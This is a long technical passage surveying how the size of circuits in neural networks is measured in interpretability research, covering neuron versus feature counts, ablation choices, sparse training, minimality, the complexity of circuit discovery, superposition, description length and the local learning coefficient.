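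The researchers studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring units. They then set every other unit to its average activation and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

Two choices in earlier comparisons made neurons look like poor units. One was to count the coordinates of an MLP's output instead of its neurons. An MLP computes an activation for each neuron and then mixes these activations to produce its output, so a few active neurons can affect almost every output coordinate. When Arora and colleagues counted neurons, the circuits were about 100 times smaller, even though both counts covered the same layers of the same model.

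Circuit size also depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, the usual method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The difference disappeared with RelP, a newer method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when computing gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost eliminated it.

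This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two nodes, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. The result also comes from short sentences built from templates, although Arora and colleagues found further support in two Gemma models. It shows that circuits of neurons need not be larger than circuits of learned features, but not that a person would find 200 neurons as easy to interpret as 200 features. Neurons have the advantage of representing a layer's activity exactly, whereas autoencoder features only approximate it, so circuits of features may need extra nodes for the error.

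### What counts as removed, and what counts as preserved

Whether a unit counts as part of the circuit can depend on what replaces its output. Suppose a neuron outputs about 5 on every prompt. Setting its output to zero may break the model, so the neuron counts as part of the circuit. Setting it to its average, or to its value on a corrupted prompt, changes almost nothing, so the search can remove the neuron. The effect on circuit size is sometimes small. When *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* compared zero and average values on networks trained on four image datasets, the average circuit sizes differed by less than 8%.

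A stricter test of faithfulness generally requires a larger circuit. On MNIST, the same work found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons when they had to match the network only on sample images, and 15.8 when a verification program also had to prove that they matched it on every slightly altered version of those images. Only 19% of the smaller circuits passed the stricter test. The proofs took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for the sampling method.

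Researchers can also mean different things by "the heads responsible for a behaviour". He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, look for heads that carry the answer. They take the outputs of a set of heads on one prompt, insert them into a run on another prompt, and measure how often the model gives the first prompt's answer. The rest of the model runs normally. Three heads are enough in GPT-2 small, and an exhaustive check found no single head or pair that was. A small set can carry the answer even if many other heads helped to compute it, which explains why this count is so much lower than the others for indirect object identification:

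| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 3 | Smallest set that transfers the answer from another prompt |
| 24 | Senthil Kumar's circuit after further training to shrink it |
| 26 | Heads with a named role in the original analysis by Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) |
| 61 | Senthil Kumar's circuit of matching accuracy in the unchanged model |

### Training a model with few connections

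Gao and colleagues wanted models whose circuits are small even when counted in the finest units. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after each training step set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels.

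Circuit size was measured on 20 purpose-written tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a mask-learning method searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target while every other node was fixed at its average activation over the training data. The size measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the tasks. The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, so a single huge circuit affects it less than it would an ordinary average.

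The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues found a similar ratio at every target loss they tried, although the circuits in both models grew as the target became stricter. Deleting the circuits from otherwise intact models severely damaged performance on the tasks.

The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes its predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved predictions and made circuits smaller. However, Gao and colleagues could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they do not expect such models to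 match the most capable dense ones.

Small circuits still took effort to understand. Gao and colleagues analysed three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about one working day on each. Part of that time went to removing unnecessary nodes that the search had left in. One circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists. A simplified diagram of the circuit has seven nodes and four edges. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the explanation leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections.

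### Concentrating one behaviour

Senthil Kumar's method, Circuit Condensation, starts with an existing model and shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour. It works in rounds:

1. Score every remaining edge with a gradient method.
2. Close the lowest-scoring 30% of the edges.
3. Train a small set of added weights so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's output.
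4. Keep the change if accuracy on the behaviour falls by no more than five percentage points and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises by no more than 5% on other text. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

This gave a smaller circuit than the best search of the unchanged model in 30 of the 32 cases (four behaviours in each of eight models). On average, the circuit had 8.1 times fewer edges. The reduction was about 18-fold for indirect object identification and for repeating a sequence seen earlier in the text, but only 2.7-fold for completing Python documentation. When Senthil Kumar ran the same rounds without step 3, the circuits were 7.4 times larger on average, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights.

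His main argument for small circuits is that a computer can test all 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit but not the 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of a 400-edge one. Of the 19 condensed circuits small enough for this test, 11 had no unnecessary edges, seven had one to three, and one had 12 edges when three would have been enough. The corresponding circuits in the unchanged models had at least 68 edges each, and so at least 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) subsets.

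He also removed edges in pairs from 48 circuits. Every circuit, including some with only three edges, had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects. Testing edges one at a time would not have revealed these interactions.

The condensed circuit belongs to a modified model, so its size is not the size of any circuit in the original model. The two models are close but not identical. The circuit gave the original model's answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and the modified model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 9% higher than the original's.

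### Equal accuracy, different sizes

Networks that behave the same can also have circuits of different sizes when measured by the same method. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one element at a time, to report the parity of the bits read so far. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then used the same kind of transfer test as for GPT-2 small to find the smallest set of hidden units in each network that carried the parity, requiring success in more than 90% of trials. This set had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one.

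These sizes are exact because the networks were small enough for He and colleagues to test every set of units, but they depend on the 90% threshold. A network whose best pair of units succeeds in 91% of trials has a size of two. If that pair succeeded in 89% of trials, the network's size would be at least three, even though the pair would be almost as good.

He and colleagues saw the same effect in five language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting weights. Two heads carried the answer in each model, but at a 95% threshold the circuit had two heads in some models and three in others. In one model, the circuit at this threshold grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy barely changed.

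### Four kinds of minimal circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates the three grades of minimality introduced earlier, and a fourth, with a network of two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ each output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ each output x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ outputs x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The network outputs the XOR of all six components. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is x₂. Removing a component takes it out of the XOR, and a circuit is faithful if it still outputs x₂ for every input.

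The whole network is *quasi-minimal*, because removing v₁ breaks it, even though removing v₆ changes nothing.

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is *locally minimal* because removing any one component breaks it. Removing v₁ makes the output 0, and removing either v₂ or v₃ alone makes it x₁ XOR x₂. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful on its own. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at three components and miss this one-component circuit.

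A *subset-minimal* circuit has no smaller faithful circuit inside it. One example is {v₂, v₄}, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂ and neither component is enough alone. But the smallest faithful circuit in the network is {v₁}, which has one component, so only {v₁} is *cardinally minimal*.

Senthil Kumar's exhaustive tests cover only subsets of each condensed circuit, so they show that 11 circuits are subset-minimal, or cardinally minimal if one considers only the circuit's own edges. There might be a smaller circuit that uses edges the method had already discarded.

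Local minimality can be misleading in this example because adding a component can break a faithful circuit, as adding v₂ to {v₁} does. If faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components never breaks it, removing unnecessary components one at a time always produces a subset-minimal circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that certain strict tests, which cover whole ranges of inputs and replacement values, are monotonic.

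Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove lower bounds on circuit size. Suppose that removing component p breaks a behaviour, and so does removing q and r together. Every faithful circuit must then contain p and at least one of q and r, so it has at least two components. The work used a solver to compute such bounds for small image classifiers. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit whose size equalled the bound, which proves that the circuit was cardinally minimal.

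### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

For larger networks, no fast method is likely to find the smallest circuit every time. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied networks made only of MLP layers. They treated neurons as the units of a circuit and set removed neurons to zero. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on a single input.

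Their proof uses the problem of finding a clique, a set of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. For any graph and any k, they build a network as follows:

1. An input neuron activates one neuron for each point in the graph.
2. There is also a neuron for each connection in the graph, which activates only if the neurons for both of its endpoints are active.
3. The output neuron activates only if at least k(k − 1)/2 connection neurons are active. This is the number of connections in a clique of k points.
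4. The question is whether a circuit with k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons can activate the output. After the input, the output and the necessary connection neurons, only k neurons remain for points. These are enough only if the k points form a clique.

For k = 3, the circuit may have eight neurons: the input, the output, three points and three connections. A fast algorithm for deciding whether such circuits exist would therefore also quickly decide whether a graph contains a clique of k points, a well-known NP-complete problem. The network has only four layers, and all its weights are 0 or 1, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks with simple weights.

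The problem is probably harder still if the circuit has to agree with the network on every possible input. Like minimising a sum of products, it is then complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, because an algorithm has to find a small circuit and also check it on every input. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or one as close to the minimum in percentage terms as the user likes.

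Quasi-minimal circuits for a single input are easy to find. One way is to put the neurons in some order and remove them from the front of the list. Since the network is faithful with no neurons removed and broken with all of them removed, a binary search can find a neuron at which faithfulness is lost. For 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit contains at least one necessary neuron but may contain many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular greedy methods can solve this easier problem, which would explain both why they often give useful results and why the circuits they find are often not minimal.

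These proofs concern the worst case and use networks constructed for the purpose. Circuits in trained networks may be easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. For a single input, researchers can translate the problem into a logical formula and try a SAT solver, which often works well on NP-complete problems of moderate size.

### Components that hide each other

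A circuit can also be small because the search missed real parts of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues explain how this depends on the direction of *activation patching*, which inserts activations from one run of a model into another. *Noising* starts with the original prompt and replaces activations with corrupted ones. *Denoising* starts with the corrupted prompt and restores the original activations.

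Suppose a node B is active only if both A₁ and A₂ are active. Corrupting either input switches B off, so noising identifies both. Denoising one input at a time identifies neither, because restoring A₁ has no effect while A₂ is still corrupted, and vice versa. If B instead needs only one of A₃ and A₄, denoising identifies both inputs, because restoring either one switches B on. Noising one input at a time then identifies neither, because the other input keeps B active.

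Chen and colleagues combine these cases in a small example with six edges. Two form an AND, two form an OR, and the last two add the results together. Both directions detect the edges that add, so the methods differ only in how much of the AND and the OR they find:

| Search | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy or mask-learning | 5 edges, one OR input missing | 5 edges, one AND input missing |
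| Gradient-based attribution | 4 edges, both OR inputs missing | 4 edges, both AND inputs missing |

A greedy noising search finds one of the OR inputs because, once it has removed A₃, removing A₄ would break the behaviour. Gradient methods score each input while the other is still working, so both appear useless. Most circuit searches use noising, which can produce a small, faithful circuit but tends to leave out alternatives.

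Chen and colleagues propose running both searches and comparing them. An edge that appears only with noising belongs to an AND, one that appears only with denoising belongs to an OR, and one that appears in both adds to its neighbours' effects. The two circuits should have about the same number of edges, or the comparison will misclassify some edges. In tests on GPT-2 small, removing one edge from a supposed OR had little effect, while removing one edge from a supposed AND did about as much damage as removing two.

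The combined method may still miss parts when ANDs and ORs are nested. In the running example f = (a + b)(c + d), suppose all four inputs are 1 in the original run and 0 in the corrupted run. A greedy noising search that tests the inputs in alphabetical order can drop a and c, so it keeps b and d. A greedy denoising search in the same order can restore a and b without changing the output from 0, so it keeps c and d. Neither search finds a, even though a and b are interchangeable in f.

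Chen and colleagues found that ORs in language models usually connect backup paths for the same function. For example, when GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, three heads called Name Movers copy the correct name to the output. If researchers ablate these heads, eight Backup Name Movers mostly take over. Senthil Kumar's condensed circuit keeps all three Name Movers but drops three of the eight backups.

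One way to check whether a circuit is missing parts is to remove it and leave everything else intact. When Senthil Kumar did this for indirect object identification, median accuracy fell from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the edges outside the condensed circuits could not perform the task by themselves. But this test was on the modified models. Disabling the behaviour in the original GPT-2 small would also require disabling the backups, because they would take over if only the three Name Movers were ablated.

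## When does size mislead about what a model computes?

The number of parts in a circuit can mislead even if the search for the circuit missed nothing. A single node may contain a very complicated function. The circuit for each input may be small only because every input gets a different circuit. In other networks, every part connects to every other part, yet the network implements a rule that can be written in a few lines.

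### Three neurons and 12 million bits

*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that d + 1 is the smallest number of neurons that can approximate every continuous function of d inputs between 0 and 1, when d is at least 2. Three neurons are therefore enough to approximate any continuous function of two inputs, however small the permitted error, and only the constants in the network change.

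Their construction stores the function as a table:

1. Divide the range of inputs into a grid of small cells, and round the function to one value per cell.
2. Write these values one after another as the digits of a single huge integer.
3. Use one neuron per input to round that input down to the nearest grid line. A weighted sum of the results gives the number of the cell.
4. Add the cell number to the huge integer and feed the sum to the last neuron, which outputs the digit for that cell.

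For example, suppose a function of one input takes the values 3, 1, 4 and 1 in four cells. A decimal version of the network would store 3141, and for an input in the third cell the last neuron would output 4. No ordinary neuron can do this, because the last neuron's activation function, which turns its weighted sum into its output, has to be a staircase that lists the digits of every integer in every base.

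Cheng and colleagues built such a network for ½ sin(πx₁)cos(πx₂) with a permitted error of 1/128. The grid had 649,636 cells, and the integer was 12,544,008 bits long. A second version stores only the differences between neighbouring cells and needs 1,508,426 bits. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples this bit count, because the grid needs twice as many lines in each direction. Both versions have three neurons whatever the permitted error.

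No encoding can avoid this growth for every function. Networks of the same shape differ only in their constants, so b bits of constants can distinguish at most 2ᵇ networks. Cheng and colleagues combine this limit with a classical count of how many functions of limited steepness differ from one another by more than the permitted error. For functions of two inputs, the number of bits needed grows with the inverse square of the error.

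However, individual functions can be much simpler than this. The test function can be written as a one-line formula, so 1.5 million bits greatly overstates its complexity, and a count of three neurons understates the network's complexity. The bit count is also a syntactic size, because it is the length of one encoding.

Training would not produce these networks, since their constants require far more precision than ordinary arithmetic provides. But a single MLP node in a circuit for GPT-2 small hides even more information, because it contains about 4.7 million weights, or 75 million bits at 16 bits each.

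### One component per data point

Smaller units can contain less hidden computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire obtained such units by splitting up a model's weights, a method called parameter decomposition. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of rank-one matrices, or *subcomponents*. A rank-one matrix computes its input's component along one direction and outputs a proportional amount of another direction.

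The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 remained in use after training. A separate network estimated the *causal importance* of each one at each position in a text. An importance of 0 means an experimenter should be able to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, while an importance of 1 means it has to stay. On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above 0 at each position, about 2% of those in use.

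A small number of components per input can be worthless as a measure, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with a counterexample. For each data point, they create a component that produces the model's output on that data point by itself and counts as important only there. They then add one more component, which is never important, so that all the components sum to the model's real weights. Each data point now has a perfect explanation with a single component, but the components form a lookup table of the training data. They reveal nothing about how the model works or what it will do with a new input.

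The problem arises even in a model with one weight, which multiplies its input by 2. Suppose there are three data points. The sensible decomposition has one component, 2, which matters for all three. The lookup table has three components of 2, one for each data point, and a leftover component of −4, so the components still sum to 2. In both decompositions, exactly one component matters for each input.

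Bushnaq and colleagues also penalise components that are used often, to discourage a single component from doing several unrelated jobs. In simplified form, each use of a component adds a penalty of log₂(1 + k), where k is the number of data points on which it is used. In the one-weight example, this favours the lookup table, whose average penalty per data point is log₂ 2 = 1, compared with log₂ 4 = 2 for the sensible decomposition.

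The lookup table fails a stricter test, in which the output must stay the same when *any combination* of unimportant components is removed, not just all of them together. On the first data point, one permitted combination keeps the first two components and removes the others. The weight is then 4, so the output is wrong. The sensible decomposition passes because it has no unimportant components.

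The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's output on one sentence and another set explains its output on a second, a model that keeps both sets should still handle both sentences correctly. In the lookup table, the components for one sentence interfere with the other.

### What the inactive parts can do

When 205 of 9,972 subcomponents are important, the other 9,767 can be removed in 2⁹⁷⁶⁷ combinations, not counting partial removals. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train and test on a sample of these combinations. They choose some at random and find others with an adversarial search. The search starts from one combination and adjusts it step by step to damage the output as much as possible, keeping the change to each subcomponent within a limit set by its importance.

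They measure the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the altered model gives every next token the same probability as the original, and grows as the probabilities differ more.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 vocabulary tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, assuming natural logarithms. After 320 steps the altered model's divergence is much higher, because the model gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. Yet the search changed only parts that the decomposition classed as unimportant.

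Random removals did much less harm, raising the model's average prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The 205 subcomponents therefore account for much, but not all, of the model's behaviour at a given position.

A description that omits the inactive parts is thus a fair approximation of the intact model. It does not reliably predict what happens when someone alters the model, because "inactive" parts can have large effects in combination. Anyone who plans to delete or edit weights needs to test the change rather than assume that the other 98% of the subcomponents are irrelevant.

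Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is the right goal. Unused parts of a network can interfere slightly with its output, and an adversary can add up many of these small effects. Requiring complete robustness could therefore rule out a good description. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the removals researchers will realistically make, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much that is. They also expect that better methods could make decompositions considerably more robust than this one.

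Counting subcomponents can also mislead because the method searches for a short description of the weights that matter for an input, while the aim is a short description of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues call the first "merely a proxy measure" for the second. One reason is that a rank-one matrix can contain several mechanisms. They cite a theoretical network that runs 64 small circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide, where the weights of eight circuits can add up to a single rank-one matrix. In some of their decompositions, one subcomponent seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along the subcomponent's direction or against it.

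A list of subcomponents also leaves out what the model's nonlinear steps do with the subcomponents' outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly subcomponents influence one another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from these graphs alone.

### Simple rules in dense networks

Interference arises because networks often represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly so. If only a few features are active at once, they interfere little. Under superposition, each neuron takes part in many features, so a circuit for one feature may include most of a layer. Gao and colleagues discouraged this sharing of neurons by training models with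 few connections, but ordinary training does not.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied an extreme case of this in a small network. The network receives 100 binary inputs, three of which are 1 at any time, and must compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. It has one layer of 1,000 neurons, and each output is a weighted sum of their activations. After training, every neuron contributed to every output. The circuit for a single AND, which takes one gate in Boolean logic, therefore contained all 1,000 neurons. Training spread the computation out this way even when the layer was large enough to give every pair its own neuron.

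The weights follow a simple pattern, though. Each neuron gives every input one of two weights, apparently at random. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons then fall into four classes:

- A: both inputs have weight 0.1
- B₁: v₁ has weight 0.1 and v₂ has weight −0.25
- B₂: v₁ has weight −0.25 and v₂ has weight 0.1
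- C: both inputs have weight −0.25

Each neuron adds a constant, here 0.05, to its weighted sum and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. Ignoring the other 98 inputs, the classes give these outputs:

| Class | Neither input is 1 | Only v₁ is 1 | Only v₂ is 1 | Both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
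| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of v₁ and v₂. Other combinations of the same four classes give other functions, such as XOR, which is (B₁ + B₂ − 2C)/0.15.

The other active inputs disturb these values, but the disturbance varies between neurons and mostly averages out. With 1,000 neurons, class A has about 560 members and class C about 60. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. A larger layer therefore runs the same algorithm more accurately, although counting neurons or edges would make it look more complex.

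The pattern has limits. Once ten or more inputs were active at a time, training began to favour cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4. Knowing the task also helped Newgas, who could group the neurons by their weights for a chosen pair of inputs. Someone examining a language model does not know in advance which grouping will reveal a rule.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* describes another regularity, in networks trained on particular lists of ANDs. The two inputs of an AND send strong signals to the same set of neurons, and each neuron in the set computes roughly x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The sets for different ANDs overlap, so each neuron seems to respond to a mix of unrelated inputs. The extraction algorithm described earlier works because the two inputs of an AND share a set. When the formulas became too large,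 the network could not fit enough sets that were sufficiently distinct, and accuracy broke down.

### How much can a layer compute in superposition?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found that a layer of n neurons can compute far fewer features than it can represent. The number it can represent grows exponentially with n, but for tasks such as evaluating a list of ANDs, it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

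The limit comes from the information the weights must hold. Suppose a network must compute 1,000 ANDs, each of some pair of 1,000 inputs. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying each AND takes about 18.93 bits, and the whole list takes about 18,930. Networks for different lists can differ only in their weights, so the weights must contain all this information. At eight bits per weight, the network needs at least 2,366 weights, and a square weight matrix of that size requires 49 neurons. Merely representing 1,000 features does not require such a list, because each feature can be assigned a random direction.

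Adler and Shavit show that a bound of this kind also holds for networks that make some mistakes. They also give a construction that computes m ANDs with on the order of √m · log m neurons, which is close to the limit. A layer can therefore compute many more features than it has neurons, but not exponentially more.

This is consistent with the three-neuron construction, because Adler and Shavit's bound on neurons assumes a fixed number of bits per weight, while Cheng and colleagues let one constant grow without limit. Both results suggest that the number of bits in the weights is a better guide to what a network can compute than the number of neurons.

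### Measuring explanations in bits

Bits are also the basis of the description-length approach of Gauderis and colleagues, introduced earlier, which looks for the shortest explanation whose error stays within a chosen limit. They divide the cost of an explanation into three parts:

L = L(wiring) + L(components) + L(interpretation)

Wiring is the amount of description needed to state how the components connect. The second term is the total amount needed to specify what each component computes. Interpretation is the amount needed to relate the components to concepts the reader already has.

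This total misleads less than a count of parts. In the three-neuron network, the wiring is trivial, but one component takes millions of bits to describe. In the lookup table, every data point adds a component to the total, even though each input uses only one. Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct each component. Otherwise, "a mathematical function" would be a valid and very short explanation of any component.

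Whether size misleads about Newgas's network depends on what the explanation has to reproduce. Listing which of the two weights each neuron gives to each input takes about 81,000 bits, since there are 100,000 choices with 0.81 bits of information each. But another random assignment would work about as well, so an explanation of how the network computes ANDs can leave out the list. Predicting this particular network's errors does require it.

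Splitting a component into simpler parts helps only if it saves more bits in describing the wiring and components than it adds in explaining the parts. If a decomposition saves 1,000 bits but its parts take 1,500 extra bits to explain, the total grows by 500 bits. Gauderis and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly shortened the representation of models and given less attention to the length of the interpretation.

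### The choice of language

The number of bits needed to describe a circuit depends on the language. For example, suppose a code lists each gate's operation, its two sources and whether each source is negated. With only ANDs and ORs, a circuit for the parity of eight inputs has 21 gates. Each gate takes 13 bits (one for the operation, five for each source and two for the negations), for a total of 273. If the language also includes XOR, seven gates of 12 bits each are enough, for a total of 84.

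Much of this difference disappears if the language allows definitions. The AND/OR language can define XOR once, using three gates and 27 bits, and then refer to it by name, which brings the total to about 111 bits. If two languages can each define the other's operations, their shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the function. A sum of products can't define new operations, so negating a function can make its shortest sum of products exponentially longer.

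A fixed difference in description length between two languages hardly matters for a large circuit, but it can determine which of two explanations of a small circuit is shorter. If one of the languages consists of a human reader's concepts, nobody knows how long the necessary definitions would be.

Gauderis and colleagues accept that description length depends on the choice of code. In their framework, a code is equivalent to a set of prior probabilities, and an object with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe. An object with probability 1/8 therefore takes three bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. They propose giving high probability to structures that researchers expect to find interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks models in the same order as the effort actually needed to interpret them, every compression also improves the explanation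 as a whole.

This guarantee is correct, but it depends on the code ranking models as people would. Whether a given code does so is an empirical question, and Gauderis and colleagues treat the link between compression and human understanding as a conjecture. They also suggest that if no compression succeeds under such a code, the model has no simpler interpretation. That follows only if the search was thorough, and searches for small circuits often miss the smallest one.

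A second objection is that description length ignores the computation needed to use a description. "The smallest circuit that fits this truth table" is a short description once the reader has the table, but finding the circuit may take a search that no computer can finish. The ordinary definition counts only length, as if the reader had unlimited computing power. Gauderis and colleagues concede that this is a poor model of people and point to *epiplexity*, a 2026 proposal by Finzi and colleagues that measures the structure an observer with limited computing power can extract.

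### The learning coefficient

Another approach is to measure how precisely training has to set the weights, without writing the network down. If many nearby settings work almost as well, the solution is simple in the sense that it takes little information to specify the weights well enough.

*Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this precise. Take a trained network at a minimum of its loss, and let V(c) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most c higher. As c shrinks, so does the volume, approximately as

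V(c) ∼ c^λ

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines the *local learning coefficient* as the exponent λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) contrasts this coefficient for a single solution with Watanabe's original coefficient for a whole class of models.

Three losses with two weights, x and y, each between −1 and 1, show what λ measures:

| Loss | Settings with loss at most c | λ |
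|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | A disc of area πc | 1 |
| x² | A strip of width 2√c | 1/2 |
| x²y² | A cross, with area roughly proportional to √c · log(1/c) | 1/2 |

A network with two weights, x and y, needs precise values for both if its loss is x² + y², but only for x if its loss is x². The loss is x²y² when the network multiplies its input by x and then by y, and the correct output is always 0. This network is right whenever either weight is 0, so its two weights count roughly as one.

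*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) distinguishes *regular* models from *singular* ones. In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions, and every small change to the weights has a measurable effect. The learning coefficient λ of a regular model is half the number of weights. Neural networks are usually singular, and their λ can be much lower.

The coefficient λ can also be interpreted in bits. Specifying one acceptable setting takes more information when the volume of acceptable settings is smaller, and each halving of c adds about λ bits. A neuron that never fires on the data, even after small changes to its weights, adds to the neuron count but not to λ. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that estimates of the coefficient have also detected differences in complexity between networks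 trained in different ways.

But λ describes only how fast the volume shrinks, not how large it is. The losses x² and 100x² both have a λ of 1/2, although the second allows a range of x only a tenth as wide at any given c. For this reason, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* estimates the volume itself at a chosen tolerance. Its method needs only a few samples, while the usual way of estimating λ takes many passes through the data.

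The three-neuron network is an extreme example of what the exponent λ leaves out. Adding any amount less than 1 to its huge integer changes none of its outputs, so the acceptable range for this constant does not shrink as c approaches 0, and the constant adds nothing to λ even though it holds 12.5 million bits. The theory is meant for smooth networks and would not normally apply to this one, but the example shows that λ measures the precision needed around a solution, not the information needed to find it.

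Exact values of the local learning coefficient are hard to obtain even for smooth networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* notes that each kind of model generally needs its own mathematical analysis, and that exact results exist for deep networks without nonlinear steps. For networks with one hidden layer, it derives an upper bound that researchers can use to check numerical estimates.

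The coefficient also depends on the architecture, the data and the loss, so two networks that compute the same function can have different values. It is one number for the whole network, so researchers cannot use it to tell which neurons perform a computation or how. They can calculate it for a single attention head by varying only that head's weights, but they have to choose the head first. If the computation is spread over several heads, as it often is in the subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found, calculating a separate value for each head may not reveal it.
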